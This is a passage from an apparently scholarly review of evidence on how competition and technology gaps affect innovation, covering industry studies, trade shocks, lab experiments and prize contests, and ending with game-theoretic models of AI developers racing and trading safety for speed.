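Hashmi revisited the question in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American manufacturing. One possible explanation, for which Hashmi found some support in the data, is that technology gaps between firms are larger in American industries than in British ones. In the one-step model, an economy with many large gaps would be on the falling half of the inverted U. The difference in results may also come from how the British and American samples were put together.

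Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition and Innovation*, found instead that over more than two decades, technology advanced faster in the more competitive American manufacturing industries, whether measured by patents or by productivity growth. The result held when they measured market power differently.

Results from one country differ so much that it would be unwise to predict even the direction of a firm's response from the average level of competition in its industry. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that firms level with their rivals try harder to innovate when competition is fierce, because in the model that effect can be strong while total innovation barely changes.

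### When a strong newcomer arrives

A new competitor with advanced technology is closer to what concerns an AI lab. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007) studied how 5,161 established British factories and other production sites fared between 1987 and 1993 when foreign companies opened new sites in the same industry. They measured entry by the newcomers' share of the industry's employment, and closeness to the technological frontier by comparing the British industry's output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

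The table shows the estimated change in the established sites' productivity growth when the entry rate rose by half a percentage point, a typical variation in the data. Average growth was about 1% a year.

| Position of the British industry | Change in annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Close to the American level (10th percentile of distance) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Middle of the range | +0.7 percentage points |
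| Far behind (90th percentile) | −0.6 percentage points |

The explanation resembles the escape-competition effect. The threat from a newcomer gives a firm near the frontier a reason to innovate, because it can survive by doing so. Research becomes less valuable to a firm far behind, which expects to lose even if it innovates.

Established firms were probably not just copying the newcomers, because firms far behind had the most to copy and their growth fell. A separate sample of 174 listed companies showed the same pattern in patents, which are a more direct sign of original work. New British-owned firms had no measurable effect in either sample, probably because few of them were at the frontier. As in the 2005 study, the economists used European and British policy reforms to account for the possibility that foreign companies chose industries where established firms were already doing well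 or badly.

These responses appeared in the year after entry, so this study is better evidence about reactions than the inverted U is. But it measures distance as the gap between a whole British industry and its American counterpart, so a firm in an industry near the frontier could still be well behind the newcomer. The study also doesn't show whether the firms near the frontier spent more on research or got more out of what they already spent.

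### The surge in Chinese imports

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports grew so fast that economists have treated them as a natural experiment. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen (2016) studied firms in twelve European countries and found that those most exposed to Chinese competition produced more patents. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017) matched American patents to company data and found that Chinese competition reduced patenting in the United States.

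Both results can fit an inverted U if American firms already faced fierce competition and European firms did not. But this explanation is hard to test without an independent estimate of where the peak lies, because either an increase or a decrease could fit the curve.

Xia, Cassiman and Wehrheim (2025), in *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation*, suspected that the problem was measuring competition across whole industries, since two electronics companies can share an industry code without selling competing products. The researchers used a language model to compare product descriptions from the annual reports of 668 American electronics and electrical appliance companies with customs descriptions of what new Chinese exporters were selling. They treated greater similarity as a sign of more direct competition. The Chinese firms arrived between 2001 and 2003, and the researchers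 tracked patents from five years before their arrival to five years after.

Measuring exposure by industry, using differences in tariffs, gave the same negative result that Autor and colleagues found, but measuring it by company reversed the result. A company three quarters of the way up the range of similarity increased its patenting by about 10% relative to one a quarter of the way up. So a competitive shock can reduce innovation across an industry while the firms that face the new rivals most directly innovate more.

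Chinese exporters might have been attracted to products where American innovation was about to accelerate. To test for this, Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis using Chinese firms that had entered eight other rich countries but not the United States, and the estimate hardly changed.

Patenting did not rise until the second or third year after the Chinese firms arrived. Meanwhile, the exposed companies' sales and profits fell, but their research spending did not change measurably as a share of assets. The spending estimate is too imprecise to show that they got more patents from the same budget, since it is compatible with anything from a 9% cut in research spending to an 8% increase for the same difference in exposure.

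The evidence is clearer on how exposed companies changed the direction of their research. They filed more patents in fields that were new to them, with no significant increase in their old fields. They put more of their effort into products and less into production methods, and their product descriptions became less like those of the Chinese firms. After five years, their profitability was no longer significantly different from that of less exposed companies.

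In the step-by-step model, a firm level with its rival can escape competition only by getting ahead. These companies also escaped it by making different products. Such a move weakens competition between two firms without necessarily changing the technological gap between them, so an observer who counts patents could mistake it for a faster race.

Patent counts can also mislead because they don't measure quality. In *Quantity vs. Value*, Lie and Yang (2025) found that American manufacturers facing Chinese competition filed more patents, but that these were worth less and had less influence on later technology. The companies moved from groundbreaking inventions to small improvements that set their products apart. In the electronics study, by contrast, patent counts weighted by later citations also rose. The results may differ because the studies cover different industries or measure competition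 and quality differently.

A firm's first reaction may also differ from its eventual one. According to Symeonidis's *Competition, innovation and the use of innovations*, F. M. Scherer and Keun Huh (1992) found that American companies on average cut research spending relative to sales soon after foreign competition intensified, but the cut did not seem to last. If companies react to lower sales before they change their strategy, a study that stops after a year or two could get the sign of the long-run effect wrong.

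China's early exporters also differed from a rival that catches up at the frontier. *How US-China trade rivalry became a trigger for innovation*, an article for managers by Xia and her co-authors, describes them as attacking the low end of the market. American companies could move to higher-end products that the newcomers couldn't yet make, but a company whose rival has just matched its best product can't do that.

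### Do rivals' research budgets move together?

Racing seems likely among drug companies, since they spend heavily on research and a patent can give the winner a valuable monopoly. For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) obtained internal records from 10 large pharmaceutical companies covering more than 17 years. The records listed spending on individual research programmes, which is much more useful than a company's total budget because the total combines many contests against different rivals.

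Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that companies matched their rivals' research spending. Companies' budgets for similar programmes were only very weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared after allowing for technological opportunity, such as a scientific advance that made an area of research more promising for everyone. They also found no correlation between companies' changes in spending, including a measure of unexpected changes that they called "news". Each company's spending on a programme was very similar from one year to the next, which suggests that research teams are costly to expand or shrink quickly.

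These results are strong evidence against simple matching, in which a company raises its budget whenever a rival does. They are weaker evidence against the race models, because many don't predict matching. In Vickers' tug-of-war, for example, when one of two level firms moves a step ahead, the leader keeps its effort the same and the laggard halves its own. The changes in their budgets would be uncorrelated even though the race caused the laggard's entire cut. A correlation averaged over leaders, laggards and level firms could hide large responses in each position. Cockburn and Henderson warn that their findings do not rule out strategic behaviour, because different theories of it predict almost any pattern of spending.

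Cockburn and Henderson's data on results are more informative. Companies' research was more productive when their rivals were doing well. In a winner-take-all race, it should have been less productive, because a rival's success uses up an opportunity. Cockburn and Henderson interpret the result as spillover from rivals' research. It also fits the idea that a rival's success can be good news about the technology, and complements Krieger's later finding that drug companies abandon projects when a similar drug fails. The data cover drug discovery (the search for promising compounds), and competition may work differently in clinical trials, where a company is closer to a product.

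Bloom, Mark Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects of a rival's research in a large panel of American companies. They could do this because some companies work on similar technology but sell to different customers, while others compete for the same customers using different technology. Research by companies with similar technology made a company more productive, whereas research by its product-market competitors reduced its stock-market value. They found weaker evidence that a company spends more on research when these competitors do.

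The distinction is useful because most rivals are close in both respects. A company whose nearest competitor spends more on research may both lose customers and gain ideas, and these effects may offset each other, leaving its own research budget almost unchanged. The study uses annual research spending, so it measures how companies adjust to rivals' effort over years and would miss a quick reaction to a single discovery.

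### Who makes the next advance?

Some researchers examine whether the leader or a laggard is more likely to innovate next, rather than comparing budgets. Hard disk drives suit this question because engineers can rank them by how much data fits on a given area of disk. According to *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company with the densest drive could take significant market share from its competitors.

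Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. The result held after controlling for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when there were many entrants. In both situations, a firm has less reason to watch one particular rival, so the difference suggests that strategy played a part. Trailing firms may also find it easier to improve because they can adopt methods the leader has already proved, but that advantage should also help firms that make drives for their own computers.

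Lerner linked the pattern to Reinganum's argument that a leader is reluctant to replace its own product. It would also fit Doraszelski's model, in which a leader can rely on its past research. In Reinganum's model, a leader that has just been overtaken tries harder if it has lost the income that made it cautious, while in Doraszelski's its effort depends on how much knowledge it has built up. Lerner's result can't separate the two explanations because it compares firms in different positions.

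Other studies have had similar findings. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites work by Tarun Khanna (1995) and by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft (2004) in which firms that are behind try to catch up. Challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position.

Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn (2020) came closer to the ideal test in *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?* They identified races from near-simultaneous patent filings on the same invention, and found that such races were common, particularly in information technology. When two firms file at almost the same time, luck largely decides which is first, so narrow winners and narrow losers should otherwise be similar. The winners went on to do significantly more follow-on research, and their later work stayed closer to the subject of the patent.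 (Near-ties between structural biologists allow a similar comparison, but the main interest there has been the quality of the work.)

This need not contradict Lerner's finding that leaders innovated less, because a patent gives the winner a legal right to stop the loser from using the invention. A disk-drive company that fell behind could still build a denser drive and win customers back. Losing should discourage a firm more when it also keeps the firm from catching up, as in the races where a laggard quits because it can't become the favourite. The comparison also measures only the difference between winners and losers. The winners may have sped up, the losers may have moved to other subjects, or both, so it is unclear whether total research rose or fell after the race.

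### Simulating competition in disk drives and processors

Two studies of technology industries go further by modeling the whole contest and choosing parameters that fit the industry's history. Economists can then remove a rival or an incentive from the model and simulate what would have happened. This gives an answer even when there is no suitable historical comparison, but the answer depends on the model, which assumes without testing that firms were playing an equilibrium.

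Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, asked why established disk-drive makers were slower than newcomers to adopt new kinds of drive between 1981 and 1998. Established makers have a reason to wait because a new drive takes sales from their old ones, but they may also want to hurry to preempt rivals. Developing the new technology may also cost them more or less than it costs a newcomer. These forces normally operate together, so comparing launch dates alone cannot separate them.

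In the version published in 2017, Igami estimated that established firms had strong motives to preempt rivals and a substantial cost advantage over newcomers. They were still slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of technology, and the loss of sales of their old products explained at least 57% of the delay. Established firms therefore had both the motive to preempt that Gilbert and Newbery described and the reluctance to replace existing products that Reinganum described, but the reluctance was stronger in this industry. A firm that adopts a new generation late may still spend heavily on improving the old one.

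In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon studied competition between Intel and AMD in PC processors. This industry resembles the duopoly of the step-by-step model more closely than most, because it has only two important firms, a clear measure of performance and frequent new products. They estimated that Intel's processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had been a monopolist.

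The reason is that processors are durable. Most buyers already own a computer, so Intel has to compete with its own older chips and can sell an upgrade only if the new chip is noticeably better. Without AMD, Intel would still face this pressure but could charge more for each upgrade. Competition from AMD therefore reduced Intel's profit from improving its chips by more than it reduced the profit from not improving them, which is the opposite of what the escape-competition effect requires.

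The simulation removes AMD permanently, so the 4.2% doesn't estimate how Intel would react if AMD suddenly caught up. The result also depends on how quickly first-time buyers arrive. Goettler and Gordon found that if they had arrived fast enough, upgrades would have mattered less and a monopolist would have innovated more slowly than Intel did with AMD as a rival.

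## What do experiments and prize contests show?

Experiments can isolate the effect of a gap between competitors, which is rarely possible with company data. Researchers can randomly assign players to start level or behind and record what they spend. They can also increase competition while keeping everything else the same.

### The one-step model as a game

Aghion and colleagues turned the one-step model into a computer game, which students in Zurich played in pairs for money. In each round, one player could buy a chance of moving up a step. A 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. The leader earned 200 points a round and the laggard earned nothing. Level players earned 100 points each in the version without competition, and nothing in the version with full competition.

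In the first experiment, with 86 students, the computer chose at random whether a pair started level or one step apart. After each round, the game had a 10% chance of ending in some sessions and an 80% chance in others, so students could expect either a long game or a short one. Leaders could not invest. Laggards had a 30% chance of catching up without investing and could pay to increase it. Aghion and colleagues analysed only the opening choices, because later positions depended on how the pair had played.

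Full competition raised level players' investment by about 10 percentage points (35%) in long games and 6 points (28%) in short ones. This is direct evidence for the escape-competition effect, because the same students played both versions and only the payoff for being level changed. Competition cut laggards' investment by about 6 points (20%) in long games and 11 points (42%) in short ones. The smaller cut in long games fits the anticipated escape-competition effect.

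For each of the two positions, the table gives the average chance of success that players bought, estimated from the paper's regressions, and the equilibrium that the rules imply for players who care only about expected earnings.

| Game | Level players | Equilibrium | Laggards | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no competition | 29% | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| Long, full competition | 39% | 35% | 25% | 5% |
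| Short, no competition | 22% | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| Short, full competition | 28% | 19% | 16% | 0% |

The averages are approximate because the regressions also adjust for the order of the games and for practice. Laggards' total chance of success was 30 percentage points higher than the table shows, because the table excludes their free chance.

Laggards invested slightly more than level players when there was no competition, but much less under full competition. So in this game, a laggard that drew level would raise its investment only if competition between level players was fierce. The original one-step model predicts a rise even under full collusion, but in that model both level firms pay for research at the same time, which makes being level less attractive. In the game, only one player invests in each round, so without competition the equilibrium investment is the same whether a player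 is behind or level. The game also leaves out the leader's response to being caught.

Students invested more than the equilibrium amount in every case. In short games with full competition, laggards stood to gain almost nothing by catching up, but on average they still invested enough for a 16% chance of doing so. Random mistakes could explain part of this, since nobody can invest less than zero. Competition changed investment in the predicted direction in all four comparisons, though usually by less than predicted.

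In a second experiment, 118 students played for 50 rounds and took turns investing, so a leader could extend its lead. Pairs were level about 10 percentage points less often with full competition than with none, as the composition effect predicts. Total innovation rose with competition. The leader's average final step was 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. The falling half of the inverted U did not appear, perhaps because laggards could catch up easily.

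Early in these longer games, players one step behind invested more when competition was fiercer, and towards the end they invested less. The anticipated escape-competition effect could also explain this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because players did not fall behind purely by chance.

### Do people give up when they fall behind?

Laboratory evidence gives less support to Harris and Vickers' model of a race with several steps. In *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap between players as the theory predicts. Tied players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so the closeness of the race may not have been the reason.

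*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studies races that never end, like Hörner's. In these models, small changes in the assumptions determine whether rivals keep competing or one gains a lasting lead, but the players' behaviour changed much less than the models predict. In most versions of the game, one player gained a lasting lead.

In a 2008 working paper, Breitmoser and colleagues found that investment was highest when rivals were close, and that this had little to do with a desire to beat the other player. The pattern fitted a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and expect their rivals to do the same. Mistakes make the predictions of race models less sharp, because a laggard that expects the leader to slip occasionally has a reason to stay in.

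Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a race much like the earlier example. The first player to reach 16 points wins a prize of 20. In each round, a player can stand still for free, walk one point at a cost of 0.2 or sprint two points at a cost of 0.8, and learns the rival's choice afterwards. If both players move, each gets an extra point as a spillover. In equilibrium, tied players sprint. Once the gap is two points or more, the trailing player quits and the leader walks to the finish.

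The experiment had 94 participants and 470 races. On average, players tried hardest when tied, and leaders tried harder than laggards. The table shows their average effort, measured by the number of points they bought in each round.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Total | Total in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 2 points | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1 |
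| 4 points | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1 |

In theory, total effort should fall by three quarters as soon as the gap reaches two points, but in practice it fell by only about a third even at a gap of four points. Players two points behind sprinted 61% of the time and stopped investing 21% of the time. They nearly always stopped once they were five or more points behind.

The extra effort rarely led to a win, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. When players started two points apart, they lost 10% to 20% of the money they could have earned together, whereas in equilibrium they would have lost none. Inexperience explains some of this, because behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session.

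Kassab and Xie assigned the starting positions, and each participant started sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. The averages in the table also cover later rounds, when players who liked to invest heavily were more likely to be in front. The difference between leaders and laggards may therefore partly reflect how much those players were already inclined to invest.

### When one lucky draw takes the lead

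Laggards try harder than leaders in some contests. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, had 96 students compete in pairs for $10. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the highest score at the end won. When students could see the best score so far, laggards drew more often than leaders. In the sixth round, if the best score was 15 or less, laggards drew 48% of the time and leaders 21%. If it was above 15, laggards drew 37% of the time and leaders 4%.

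The difference from Kassab and Xie's race arises because a laggard here can take the lead from any distance with one lucky draw, while a player four points behind in their race needs several good rounds. Like Arrow's monopolist, the leader also has less to gain, because another draw may only replace a score that was already winning.

Both players drew less as the best score rose. But in this contest, a higher best score makes any further advance harder for both players, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a wider gap.

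Showing contestants the best score reduced total effort from 8.5 draws per contest to 7.5. Hudja and colleagues' theory predicted a fall because, with only ten rounds, a contestant who is behind may have too little time to beat a high score. The same theory predicts that a leaderboard would increase effort in a long enough contest.

### Leaderboards in real prize contests

Kaggle, an online platform for data science, runs contests in which teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Teams can enter repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each entry's score on part of the data. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 of these contests, with an average prize of about $30,000 and nearly 900 teams each.

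Lemus and Marshall compared the number of entries shortly before and after someone suddenly raised the best score, over about four days on either side in a typical contest. Entries fell by about 2% overall after a jump. Teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the others submitted about 4% less.

Here, a breakthrough seems to spur on the strongest rivals and discourage the rest. But final rank is a poor measure of how strong a team was at the time of the breakthrough, because a team that responds by working harder is more likely to finish in the top ten. The top-ten figure may also include further entries from the team that set the new record. The number of entries is only a rough measure of effort, since teams can work harder on each entry without submitting more.

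Falling behind also made teams more likely to quit. About 6% of entries were a team's last, and the probability that an entry was the last rose by nearly 3 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the team's score trailed the best one. This link was almost absent among teams with scores in the top quarter, so the teams discouraged were mainly those with little chance of winning.

Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 small contests for students, half of them with a leaderboard. Each had five invited students and a $50 gift card as the prize. Contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 entries, compared with about 8 for the others, and their best scores were higher. The comparison overstates the effect of rivalry, because students without a leaderboard got no feedback even on their own entries. Students with a leaderboard could use their scores to improve their predictions, so they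 would have had a reason to enter repeatedly even without rivals.

Lemus and Marshall simulated the larger contests with only rivals' scores hidden. Entries fell by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%, mainly because stronger teams entered less often. In about a fifth of contests, though, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

A burst of new records after a breakthrough is also weak evidence that rivals are trying harder. Yin and Wang analysed records in nine fields, including 2,067 Kaggle contests and 385 AI tasks, in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026). New records tended to come in clusters, with long gaps between them. They measured these gaps in attempts instead of days, so a rush of extra attempts cannot explain the clusters. They suggest that a radical advance opens the way to a series of smaller improvements. Rivals could therefore beat one another's records in quick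 succession without making more attempts than before.

### Golfers and half-time scores

Sport offers long records of people competing for large rewards. The economist Jennifer Brown (2011) tested whether golfers did worse when they faced Tiger Woods, then by far the best player. She compared the same golfers' scores on the same courses with and without Woods in the tournament, according to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons*. His presence added about 0.8 strokes to a rival's score over four rounds, or roughly 0.3%. One explanation is that golfers try less hard when they have little chance of winning.

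Other economists later obtained a similar estimate from golf, but could not rule out that a superstar has no effect on highly ranked players. They found little robust evidence of a superstar effect elsewhere. Scores also don't measure effort directly, since a golfer under pressure may try harder and play worse.

Jonah Berger and Devin Pope (2011) found the opposite response to a small deficit. Professional and college basketball teams that were slightly behind at half-time were more likely to win than they would otherwise have been, as if the deficit had motivated them.

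The result has not held up. Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2022), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, found no such effect in Australian football, American football or rugby. In basketball, they found it only in men's professional games from the years Berger and Pope had studied, and not in other years, college games or the women's professional league. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues pooled the results, they could not rule out that being slightly behind has no effect on winning.

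Even a reliable effect would show only that the trailing team gained on its opponent, which could happen whether both teams tried harder or both relaxed. Athletes are also poor stand-ins for companies because they can't hire more people or buy more equipment during a match.

### From players to companies

The experiments test how people respond to payoffs that researchers have chosen. In the Zurich experiment, level players earned nothing under fierce competition. The students' response supports the idea that low profits lead to greater effort, but whether two companies with equally good products earn so little depends on their market.

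Players could also always afford the next round. The Zurich students began with enough points to cover any likely losses, and earned about $45 on average in the first experiment. A company that falls behind may need to raise money from investors who doubt that it can catch up, so it could drop out sooner than a student would, even if its managers wanted to continue.

Players in the experiments can change their effort in every round at no cost, whereas a company must hire staff, build facilities or end agreements. Long-term contracts can also keep a company spending after its prospects have worsened. These constraints may be why the drug companies in Cockburn and Henderson's study adjusted their budgets so slowly. The laboratory results may therefore be a better guide to the direction of a company's response than to its speed.

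Players in the experiments usually knew what each step cost and how likely it was to succeed, so they learned nothing about the technology from a rival's success. The Kaggle contests are more realistic in this respect, because a high score shows that better predictions are possible. They also attract skilled people who choose how much work to do. But most teams have a single member, with no investors or staff to consider.

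Companies might make fewer mistakes than students because they have more money at stake and more time to plan. But they get fewer chances to practise, and practice brought Kassab and Xie's participants closer to the equilibrium. Personal traits affected effort too. Hudja and colleagues found that cautious students drew less often, and that in four-player contests, students prone to the sunk-cost fallacy drew more often when behind. Managers may share that tendency, though a board or outside investor can overrule them.

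These differences make the size of the responses in the experiments a poor guide to research budgets. The direction of the escape-competition effect is more likely to carry over to companies, because it requires only that a company notice how little it earns while level with its rivals. The finding that laggards keep trying when the gap is moderate is less secure, since it may depend on small stakes and easy funding. None of the experiments lets a player move faster by taking less care, as an AI lab can.

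## Does a close race make developers less careful?

A developer that wants to beat a rival can spend more on research, or it can take more risks with the budget it has. It might bet on an unproven method, publish before checking its results or skip safety tests. If an unproven method fails, the developer bears most of the loss, but an AI disaster could also harm its rivals and everyone else.

### Who gambles?

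Suppose two firms are two and a half steps apart with one round of research left, and the firm in front at the end wins everything. A safe method moves a firm forward one step. A risky method moves it three steps with a probability of one third and otherwise achieves nothing, so both methods gain one step on average. The laggard has nothing to lose by using the risky method, but the leader uses the safe method because this guarantees it a win.

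If the gap is only one and a half steps, a laggard that gambles beats a cautious leader one time in three. If the leader gambles too, the laggard wins only when its gamble succeeds and the leader's fails, which happens 22% of the time, so the leader also gambles. The laggard gambles at either distance, but the leader gambles only when the race is close.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied players who can change how much their relative position fluctuates, but not its average direction. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under another condition, both players take risks. Chen et al. found a similar pattern in a model of fund managers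 competing for first place. Trailing managers take as much risk as they can. The leader does too, unless its lead is large enough to protect.

A laggard may also choose an unusual method because copying the leader's would leave it behind. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard accepts a less promising line of research because its results depend less on whether the leader's approach works. The leader then tends to pull further ahead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower favours a riskier path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

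*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) adds the assumption that the further a follower falls behind, the more of the leader's techniques it has to learn before it can use the standard method. Beyond a certain gap, it switches to a long shot that doesn't require them. Andrews' example is two IBM researchers in Zurich who discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s. Most specialists were working on organic compounds, in which neither researcher was an expert. In Andrews' simulations, making the long shot cheaper also reduces effort in close races, because falling far behind becomes less of a threat.

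In all these models, a firm whose gamble fails loses only progress or money. The models explain why a trailing lab might bet on an unusual design, but the lab could still test that design thoroughly.

### Rushed results in structural biology

Structural biologists compete to be first to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which assigns each structure objective quality measures, so researchers can check whether competition leads to worse work.

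In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that proteins with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and that scientists finished the structures of those proteins faster and to a lower standard. In their model, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks losing the race to publish. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them the most.

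The link between a protein's potential and lower-quality structures was weaker for scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. This suggests that rivalry explains at least part of the link, though promising proteins might also be harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimated that improving the low-quality structures deposited since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

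According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the losing team in this field is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and its paper gets 21% fewer citations. Scientists cut corners even though the loser still gets a good deal of credit. However, the study compares more and less competitive projects, and doesn't show how a team responds when it learns that a rival is close. Other scientists can also redo a poor structure later, whereas the damage from a serious AI accident may not be reparable.

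### Cutting safety to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI by modelling several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory, with 1 meaning that the team considers this as bad as a disaster.

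Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3, and would prefer that chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2, so that its rival could win only by giving up safety entirely. The probability of disaster is then 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4.

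In general, the leader's safety level in this model is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore dangerous even if the leader would prefer to be careful, and a team with a large enough lead takes no risk.

Armstrong and his co-authors also compared races in which teams know more or less about each other. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the probability of disaster rises to 67%. The risk rises because public information makes the leading team more careful only if its lead is above 0.5, and most leads are smaller, which makes the leader less careful.

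In *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams also increases the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. With five teams in the same example, the probability of disaster is 80% without information and 83% with it.

The teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so a team can't slow down, show its rival that it has done so and wait for the rival to follow. Fudenberg and Koh summarise two later papers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let racers learn more about a risky technology by waiting, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) again have developers choose only once, but they add market structure and find that dividing an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

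### How far level rivals will go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh treat care as a decision about when to stop. Two firms advance at the same speed, and the risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped. If its rival has stopped, a firm keeps going as long as

(1/*π*) × d*π*/d*t*₁ > *λ*

where *π* is its profit per unit of time, *t*₁ is the level of its technology and *λ* is the hazard rate of disaster. Advancing a little further raises all the firm's future profits by the proportion on the left, but puts all of them at risk with the probability on the right. The interest rate doesn't affect the comparison.

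Suppose the firms share a market of fixed size, the first firm's share is *t*₁²/(*t*₁² + *t*₂²), and the hazard is 0.05 a month. If both have reached *t* = 10 and one continues alone for another month, its share rises from 50% to about 55%, a proportional gain of nearly 10%, which is roughly twice the risk. When the firms are level, the proportional rate of gain from continuing is 1/*t* a month, so both stop at *t* = 20, where it has fallen to the hazard of 0.05.

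The two firms stop together because each can see what the other does. If one firm stops at month 20, the other would gain less than 5% a month by continuing, so it stops too. If one stops at month 10, the other continues until nearly month 14 and takes about two thirds of the market, so neither wants to stop that early.

At month 20, each firm has half the market, the same share it would have had if both had stopped in the first month. Neither has gained anything from the race, and the probability of a disaster by month 20 is 63%.

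The danger comes from how close the firms are. If a firm at *t* = 20 had a rival that had stopped at *t* = 10, continuing would raise its profits by only 2% a month, so it would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress. This fits many ways of dividing a market, but it rules out cases in which a strong rival makes further progress less worthwhile.

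Fiercer competition for market share also leads level firms to take greater risks. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, profit grows with a firm's own technology and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms split the market equally regardless of what they do, they stop at *t* = 1.0, by which time the probability of disaster is 22%. If a one-unit lead wins 73% of the market, they continue until *t* = 3.5, and the probability rises to 78%. This resembles the escape-competition effect, except that the firms respond by accepting more danger instead of spending more.

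These results assume that the danger ends when development stops. If the technology remains dangerous after the firms stop improving it, stopping protects them only from further increases in the hazard. A firm then compares its gain with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard. In the market-share example the hazard is constant, so the firms would never stop. Higher background risk can prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

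### Slow news and distrust

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows what happens when firms learn slowly that a rival has stopped. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The interest rate is 10%, and the hazard of disaster is 1 a year while either firm continues. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop immediately.

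Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. A joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much to each firm as racing, so even a 6% chance that the rival will notice before the disaster justifies stopping first. With less danger, firms need to learn of a stop sooner. If the hazard were 0.6, the limit would be seven years.

Distrust between the firms does more harm. Suppose news takes two years on average and each firm suspects that its rival is the "crazy type" that never stops. If each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Above about 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first. If each thinks the chance is 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is very dangerous.

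Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help distrustful firms. They can both stop at an agreed date, or one can stop first and the other can follow after seeing it stop. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, since its rival will follow sooner. But it also gives a firm more reason to break an agreement to stop together, because the firm can keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, which now happens sooner. When each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can stop together if the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

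In Armstrong's model, teams are safer when they know less about each other's capabilities, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms usually benefit from seeing whether a rival has stopped. Knowing that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to cut safety, but being able to see a rival slow down gives it a reason to slow down too.

### Can a leader afford to wait?

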